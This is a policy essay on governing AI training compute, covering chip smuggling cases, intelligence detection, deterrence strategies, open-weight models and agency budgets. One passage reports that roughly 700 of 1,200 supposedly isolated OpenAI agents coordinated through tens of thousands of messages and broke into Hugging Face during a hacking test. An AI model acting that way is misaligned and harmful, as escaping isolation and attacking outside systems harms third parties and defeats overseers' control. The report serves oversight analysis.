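Criminal cases give firmer evidence of individual schemes. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. At about $31,000 per H100, the price Scher and colleagues use, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, so one smuggling network could have handled enough for a training run at the EU threshold.

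Other cases vary greatly in size. Florida prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over a scheme that included exporting about 400 older A100 chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which shows that another government can sometimes act under its own law.

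These cases show that investigators can catch large traders, but not what share of the trade they catch. More prosecutions could mean better policing, more smuggling or both. Some trade may also have moved from selling chips to renting them. Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

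Governments in the region can make enforcement easier or harder. BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or further limit chip exports to them. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips that can verify their location would give the American and Malaysian governments better leads.

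### What intelligence can find

Intelligence agencies can look for a project whose owner declares nothing and sells nothing. Their chances of finding it depend on its size and the kind of source they use.

Satellites are most useful for large sites. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, each H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling and networking. A cluster large enough to cross California's threshold in 100 days would need about 36 megawatts, and an analyst could look for new power lines and cooling equipment. A cluster that crossed the EU threshold in the same time would need less than 4 megawatts, and 758 H100s would need about 1 megawatt. An existing industrial building could supply that much power without any visible change.

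Procurement records can point to smaller projects. They list purchases of chips, network equipment and transformers, and sometimes name the organisation that will use them. Journalists found Shenzhen University's use of restricted chips this way. But many ordinary companies buy a few thousand chips, so an order of that size attracts little attention unless an agency already suspects the buyer.

Financial records are especially useful for identifying front companies, because two firms that appear unrelated may share a bank account or a source of funds. Since 2022, FinCEN and BIS have asked American banks to report payments that suggest export control evasion. By September 2023, banks had reported nearly $1 billion of transactions that they suspected were linked to evasion of the controls on Russia, though these reports did not prove any offence. The method is much weaker where payments pass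 through banks in an uncooperative country.

Human sources can reveal a project of any size, because they depend on the people involved and not on how much power it uses. American and British agencies learned about Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear trading network partly through informants, and what they learned led to the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Satellites alone could hardly have exposed a business spread among so many companies. As with whistleblowers, a small and loyal team has far fewer potential informants.

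Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002, American agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Analysts could make a similar mistake about a data centre, since its appearance reveals little about what it computes. A government should seek more than one kind of source before it accuses another state.

Even accurate detection carries no penalty by itself. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The disclosure helped build support for tougher UN sanctions the next year, but Iran kept the plant and later enriched uranium there.

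Intelligence can be more useful against a private actor, because governments can often cut off its supplies without punishing it. They might warn a cloud provider, stop a shipment or ask the host country to seize the chips. But an agency may be reluctant to share what it knows if that would reveal an informant or a method it hopes to use again.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement limited the training of models or required either government to report it.

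After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Neither government appears to have announced limits on training runs or any sharing of compute data by December.

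An incident channel could still make intelligence more useful. If one government saw signs of a dangerous project in the other country, it could ask for an explanation before responding. But this would work only if the other government answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Export controls complicate the talks. BIS issued its rule less than two months after the summit, and China may see the rule as a reason to share less. But BIS can grant licences case by case, so the United States can offer them in return for inspections or information. This makes the rule more useful in a negotiation than an unconditional ban on chip exports.

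### Deterrence for rivals and denial for rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, recommends deterrence for rival states and non-proliferation for terrorists and other rogue actors. The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, includes making more chips at home and adopting AI in the armed forces.

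Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance by building AI far more capable than humans, its rivals would feel threatened and sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, then move to cyberattacks and ultimately to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, a state should hesitate to start. The three argue that major powers already face a situation close to this, and recommend making it more stable by communicating more clearly and building data centres away from cities.

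They recommend denying rogue actors the means to build or use dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect model weights from theft, and models would have safeguards against misuse. These measures resemble the controls on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and don't depend on deterring people who may have little to lose.

The roles of export controls, intelligence and diplomacy depend on which actors each can affect. Export controls can't completely stop a rival state, because it can make or buy too many chips, but it has valuable data centres and other assets to protect. A terrorist group has few assets to threaten, but it needs other people's chips or models.

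MAIM differs from a fine because sabotage can remove the gain itself. Suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing a project in time, and sabotage then works half the time. The project would survive with a probability of

1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

A state that expected an enormous advantage might accept those odds. If spreading the project over many sites halved the chance of detection, the probability of survival would rise to 0.8. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the strategy depends on intelligence.

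Several objections concern this dependence. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs red lines that states can agree on and monitor. An attempt to build superintelligence may have no obvious starting point, since the same data centre could train an ordinary commercial model. A state might therefore strike a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. A vague red line can still deter a cautious government, but it makes such mistakes more likely.

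Critics also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question whether threats of sabotage would produce a stable balance. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, while MAIM requires a state to attack first because of what a rival might build. If both states have nuclear weapons, bombing a data centre could start the war the strategy is meant to avoid.

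Sabotage may also lead states to hide their projects. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but did not end Iran's enrichment. A state that feared attacks on its largest data centres would have a reason to use distributed training despite the wasted compute. Its rivals would then find the project harder to detect.

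State-backed front companies don't fit either half of the strategy well. To a chip seller, such a company looks like a private buyer, so the natural response is to deny it chips. If it trains a dangerous model anyway, a threat against the government behind it is less credible unless rivals can prove who directed the company. Export controls based on ownership can help because a supplier may refuse a customer whose ownership is unclear without proving who is behind it.

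### Which tool leads for each actor

The ratings below are inferences from the evidence so far. "Leads" marks the tool most likely to change what the actor does, and "supports" marks one that makes the leading tool work better or fills part of a gap.

| Actor | Reporting rules | Export controls | Intelligence | Diplomacy and deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small actor | Little effect | Little effect | Supports | Little effect | Its runs fall below current thresholds, so no tool leads and police mostly depend on tips |
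| Startup or mid-sized firm at home | Leads | Little effect | Supports | Little effect | It has assets and a reputation to lose, and it can get chips without importing them itself |
| Front company at home | Supports | Little effect | Leads | Little effect | Fines barely hurt it, but investigators who find its chips may be able to seize them |
| Intermediate actor abroad with owners in a listed country | Little effect | Leads | Supports | Supports | Its suppliers need American chips, and the host government can inspect them |
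| Frontier company at home | Leads | Little effect | Supports | Little effect | Its sites are visible, and hiding a large run would cost more than reporting it |
| Frontier company in a rival state | Supports | Leads | Supports | Supports | It needs many chips, and may have to report if it sells its models in a market such as the EU |
| State inside a treaty | Supports | Supports | Supports | Leads | It controls its own police, so only other governments can penalise it |
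| State outside a treaty that imports its chips | Little effect | Leads | Supports | Supports | It has no duty to report, but sellers can refuse to supply it |
| State outside a treaty with its own chip industry | Little effect | Supports | Supports | Leads | Denial can slow it, but stopping it requires an agreement or a credible threat |

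## Should oversight concentrate on intermediate actors?

Reporting rules work best on companies at home, both the frontier companies and the smaller firms behind them. An agency that enforces the rules can't watch all of these equally closely. There is a simple argument for spending most of its budget on intermediate actors:

1. Authorities can already see frontier companies, which mostly report anyway.
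2. Governments, and the projects they direct, don't answer to reporting rules.
3. Small actors can't afford a training run above the thresholds.
4. Extra enforcement therefore changes behaviour mainly among the actors in between.

The argument for concentrating oversight on intermediate actors is that extra enforcement changes an actor's behaviour only if it pushes the chance of detection past the point at which the actor is indifferent between hiding and reporting. Suppose an agency raises that chance from 20 to 30 percent. Of the invented actors, the resident firm, whose indifference point is 25 percent, begins to report. The frontier company was already reporting, and the front company keeps hiding because it has so little to lose.

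### Do the premises hold?

Authorities can see a frontier company's buildings, staff and accounts, but not what its models do inside the buildings. The first premise is therefore true of the company but not of much of what it does.

Governments are mostly hard to deter with reporting rules, but a front company with an intermediate budget can be as hard to deter as the state behind it. Governments may at least find it easier to negotiate over private groups than over their own projects. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by such groups.

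Whether small actors can reach the thresholds depends on where lawmakers set them, and developers may be able to train a capable model without reaching them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, from two other Chinese developers, took a little over 4 × 10²⁴. All three estimates are below the EU threshold, although they may leave out some kinds of compute that the EU counts. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The original GPT-4, trained with more than three times as much compute, scored 126.

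At the illustrative rental price used earlier, Kimi K2.5's compute would cost about $8 million, which a small actor could afford. But a small actor couldn't easily repeat the work, because the final run is only part of the expense. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute for experiments than for final runs. These estimates suggest that a model threshold can miss the intermediate developers it would be most useful to know about.

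The conclusion also depends on how strict the rule is. If the rule requires only a report, the resident firm files it even without enforcement. An additional inspector therefore changes the firm's decision only if the firm expects the report to lead to a ban or something nearly as costly. The argument also relies on the number of changed decisions, which may be a poor measure of reduced harm. An inspector who persuades ten startups to file forms could reduce harm less than one who finds a serious fault at a single large laboratory.

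### The gravest risks may come from frontier companies

New capabilities usually appear first at the developers that spend the most. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why this can continue even as training becomes more efficient. Greater efficiency lets more actors reach a given level of performance (the access effect), but it also lets every actor get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). The largest spender therefore advances while others reach its earlier level.

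A compute report reveals little about how a company handles those capabilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

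METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Knowing the training compute of every model involved would not have revealed any of this to an authority.

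Supporters of concentrating on intermediate actors can reply that supervising a known company is a separate job from finding an unknown training run. More compute reports would do little to improve supervision, which needs people with access to the company. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that governments require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. It also suggests stationing inspectors permanently at developers' premises, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

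The reply supports only a narrower claim, that money for finding unreported runs should go towards intermediate actors. It doesn't show how much of its budget an agency should spend on finding these runs. If the same agency also has to pay for inspectors at frontier companies, spending more on intermediate actors leaves less money for those inspectors.

### Intermediate actors can get capable models in other ways

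An actor that wants a capable model can often download one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements of the lag differ, but most are still in months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for October 2026. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, argues that public benchmarks understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, cautions that standard tests use simple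 set-ups that differ from the tools models are trained to work with.

Being able to download a model also makes a secret training run look like a bad investment. The $31 million hidden run that Rahman describes, at the EU threshold, would match a centralized run only slightly larger than the one that produced Kimi K2.5, which is free to download. Newer algorithms might make the secret model better, but its developer would need researchers as good as those at Moonshot, which made Kimi K2.5.

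In the deterrence condition, an outside option lowers B, the gain from avoiding the rule. Suppose a secret model would be worth $30 million to a criminal group, and an open-weight model is worth $25 million to it. A secret training run would add only $5 million, so the group won't pay $20 million to hide it. The authority would see perfect compliance, but the group would still have most of the capability the authority worried about.

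Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also fine-tune the model, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, works even when the weights are secret. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes Anthropic's allegations that three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. One researcher estimates that these exchanges produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens in one important stage of training its R1 model. CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can measure how much the copied data improved their models, because that would require training the same model with and without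 it.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train the model. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Requiring frontier companies to protect their weights would do more to prevent theft than searching for hidden clusters.

The best reply is that these options narrow the gap between rich and poor developers without closing it. Epoch AI reviews the evidence on distillation and tentatively concludes that it can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute, but probably not a tenfold one. DeepSeek's R1 scored 72 percent on a set of difficult science questions, while a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. An actor that wants frontier performance across many fields therefore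 still needs a great deal of compute. But Epoch AI expects distillation to save much more compute for a narrow capability, which may be all a criminal group wants.

The usual providers might also stop publishing open-weight models. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter most for the spread of capabilities if that happens. Watching intermediate actors would then be more valuable than it is now.

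Some intermediate developers supply everyone else's outside option by publishing their models' weights. Two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Oversight before release could affect everyone who would later download their models. However, both companies are in China, where American and European authorities have little reach, and policymakers currently focus less on open models than on closed ones. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

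### Falling costs will bring small actors into range

Dean Ball criticised compute thresholds on these grounds soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's earlier AI safety bill, in 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more startups as compute becomes cheaper. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare them, they exempt models as capable as those they first meant to cover, because developers also learn to use compute more efficiently.

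A simple calculation shows how quickly a small actor could reach a given capability. Let C be today's cost of the training run and g the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If the price of compute stays the same, the cost reaches $10 million, the most a small actor can spend, after

t = ln(C / $10 million) / ln(g) years

Barnett cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. An ordinary run at California's threshold costs about $140 million. A small actor could afford to match its capability after 2.4 years if g is 3, or after about eight months if g is 60. The matching run would use about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods.

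The performance effect partly answers this objection. By the time a small actor can train such a model, frontier companies will have had one for months or years, and defenders will have had the same time to prepare. Watching intermediate actors also lets an authority see the group that will get the capability next. But this focus can't last indefinitely, because each fall in cost adds more actors than an agency can watch.

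Barnett would slow that growth by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering those buyers towards the cloud. Most chips would then stay in a few large data centres that authorities can track. This would make oversight easier, but startups would have to rent computing power from companies such as Google and Amazon, which also compete with them.

### Is distributed training a policy problem yet?

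Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about distributed training were overstated. They argued that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, however many sites the training uses. A government could follow those companies' chip purchases. A secret developer would also need to lay fibre-optic cables between its sites, which takes conspicuous construction work.

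This argument is convincing for the largest models. It applies much less to runs near the EU threshold, which thousands of chips could complete in a few months, and Covenant-72B's contributors needed no special cables. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning could weaken the argument.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, but it doesn't expect them to trail very far behind, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. These projects could then train increasingly large models that escape regulation aimed at large data centres. Large training runs may also stop being physically detectable within a decade, which Ansari treats as the strongest sceptical argument that supporters of compute governance have to answer.

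Barnett would act before anyone can tell which forecast is right, because he considers progress in distributed training difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. He also doubts that governments would recognise the point of no return when they reached it. His case is strongest for a government that wants to be able to halt AI development later. He accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training is less useful to a government that would settle for legal liability or reports from developers. Such a government would risk little by waiting a year or two to regulate decentralised networks, provided it started recording who owns chips in the meantime.

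### Most intermediate actors obey the law

A fixed compliance cost burdens a small company much more than a large one. If a rule required $500,000 a year of legal and technical work, that cost would equal 2.5 percent of a startup's $20 million compute budget, but only about 0.001 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. A rule aimed at intermediate actors could therefore protect the frontier companies from competition.

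Research could suffer too. Ball points out that most universities have at most a few hundred GPUs, and that distributed training could let them pool these. Suppose four universities each contributed 300 H100s to a joint project. If an authority required registration above 1,000 H100-equivalents and counted linked sites together, the project would have to register, though no university would have to on its own.

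Decentralised projects might also bring benefits that large companies can't easily provide. Kryś and colleagues suggest that these projects could train on private data, such as readings from cars, without the owners having to hand it over. Collectively owned models could also reduce the concentration of power in a few companies. Kryś and colleagues don't say whether decentralisation is good or bad overall. They recommend judging it by marginal risk, meaning the risk a project adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. If decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve, they think governments may not need to intervene.

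By that test, Covenant-72B added little risk, because anyone could already download a much better model. Training a model as capable as the newest closed ones and publishing its weights would add far more, even if the developers had the best intentions.

Ball fears that heavy rules would drive AI development underground, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. The deterrence condition partly supports him, since a harsher rule gives developers more reason to hide. Asking less of lawful firms would address this concern. As long as filing doesn't lead to a ban, a short confidential form would take a startup only a few hours, and an agency could save more demanding requests for companies it had specific reason to suspect.

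### Preparing for capabilities that spread anyway

A government could spend less on detecting dangerous projects and more on limiting the harm they can do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls limiting harm in this way "adaptation" and contrasts it with measures that change which capabilities exist or who can use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of what it calls "resilience", such as DNA synthesis companies screening orders for dangerous sequences and organisations rehearsing their response to cyberattacks.

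These measures work regardless of who has the model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Shipping fixes sooner after publishing them would protect users against criminals, states and hobbyists. Reporting rules would not prevent these attacks, because the attacker does not need a training run.

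Policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading. AISI similarly treats the lag of open-weight models, which it puts at 4 to 7 months, as preparation time for defenders. That is enough time to repair known weaknesses but probably not to replace a hospital's old computers.

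The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Non-proliferation was enforceable to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Frontier training has a similar bottleneck in its need for large clusters, but there is no such bottleneck for published weights.

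Resilience is a weaker alternative than this suggests if it has to replace detection completely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but defenders can be slower than attackers. A critic told The Next Web that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues that preparation should reinforce governance, not replace it. Delaying a dangerous model by six months is worth much more if hospitals, software companies and laboratories use that time to prepare.

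### Three ways to spend the same budget

Suppose an agency has $20 million a year and is responsible for 5 frontier companies and 200 intermediate firms with large clusters. All the numbers in this comparison are invented. In an average year, one frontier company has a serious safety failure that it doesn't disclose. Four intermediate firms would hide a training run if they expected to get away with it. Three of these resemble the resident firm and would report the run if the chance of detection were above 25 percent. The fourth is a front company that would hide the run whatever the chance of detection.

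| Design | How the agency spends $20 million | Frontier failures found | Hidden runs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep audits | $4 million on each frontier company | 60% | 0% |
| Broad registration | $100,000 on registering and checking each intermediate firm | 0% | 60% |
| Light registration | $10,000 on each intermediate firm, then 36 investigations at $500,000 each | 30% | 40% |

Count the harm from one hidden run as 1 and the harm from one frontier failure as 4, and assume that the agency prevents the harm from anything it finds. Broad registration deters the three resident firms and catches the front company 60 percent of the time, so it prevents 3.6 units of harm a year. Light registration also deters the three firms. It catches the front company 40 percent of the time and finds 30 percent of frontier failures, which gives

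3 + 0.4 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.6

Deep audits prevent 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Deep audits | Broad registration | Light registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 2.4 | 3.6 | **4.6** |
| Light registration finds 20% of hidden runs, not 40% | 2.4 | **3.6** | 2.0 |
| A frontier failure does 12 times the harm of a hidden run | **7.2** | 3.6 | 7.0 |
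| 70% of the harm from hidden runs would happen anyway, through open-weight models | **2.4** | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| The rule requires only a report, so the three resident firms never hide | **2.4** | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Light registration drops from first to last in the ranking when its detection rate falls from 40 to 20 percent. All three resident firms begin to hide at 20 percent because that rate is below the point where hiding and complying are equally attractive to them. The design therefore depends on good leads from chip sellers, cloud providers and insiders. Without them, the agency would have to guess which firms to investigate.

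Deep audits come first in the last two rows, which are closest to conditions in 2026. Stopping a hidden run achieves little because good open-weight models are already available, and few firms have a reason to hide one because current laws mostly require documents. The case for concentrating on intermediate actors becomes stronger if governments start to ban training runs or if developers stop publishing capable models.

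Broad registration works better than light registration only when the agency lacks good leads under light registration, and falling costs could remove even that advantage by increasing the number of intermediate firms. If the number tripled, the agency could spend only a third as much on each firm. Its detection rate might fall from 60 to about 20 percent, and broad registration would no longer deter the resident firms either.

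The designs also place different burdens on lawful firms. If each firm spent $150,000 a year on broad registration, the 200 firms would together spend $30 million, more than the agency's whole budget. Light registration might cost each firm $10,000 a year and each investigated company another $250,000, for a total of about $11 million. But once the three resident firms report, only the front company is hiding a run, so at least 35 of the 36 investigations each year would examine companies that had not hidden a run.
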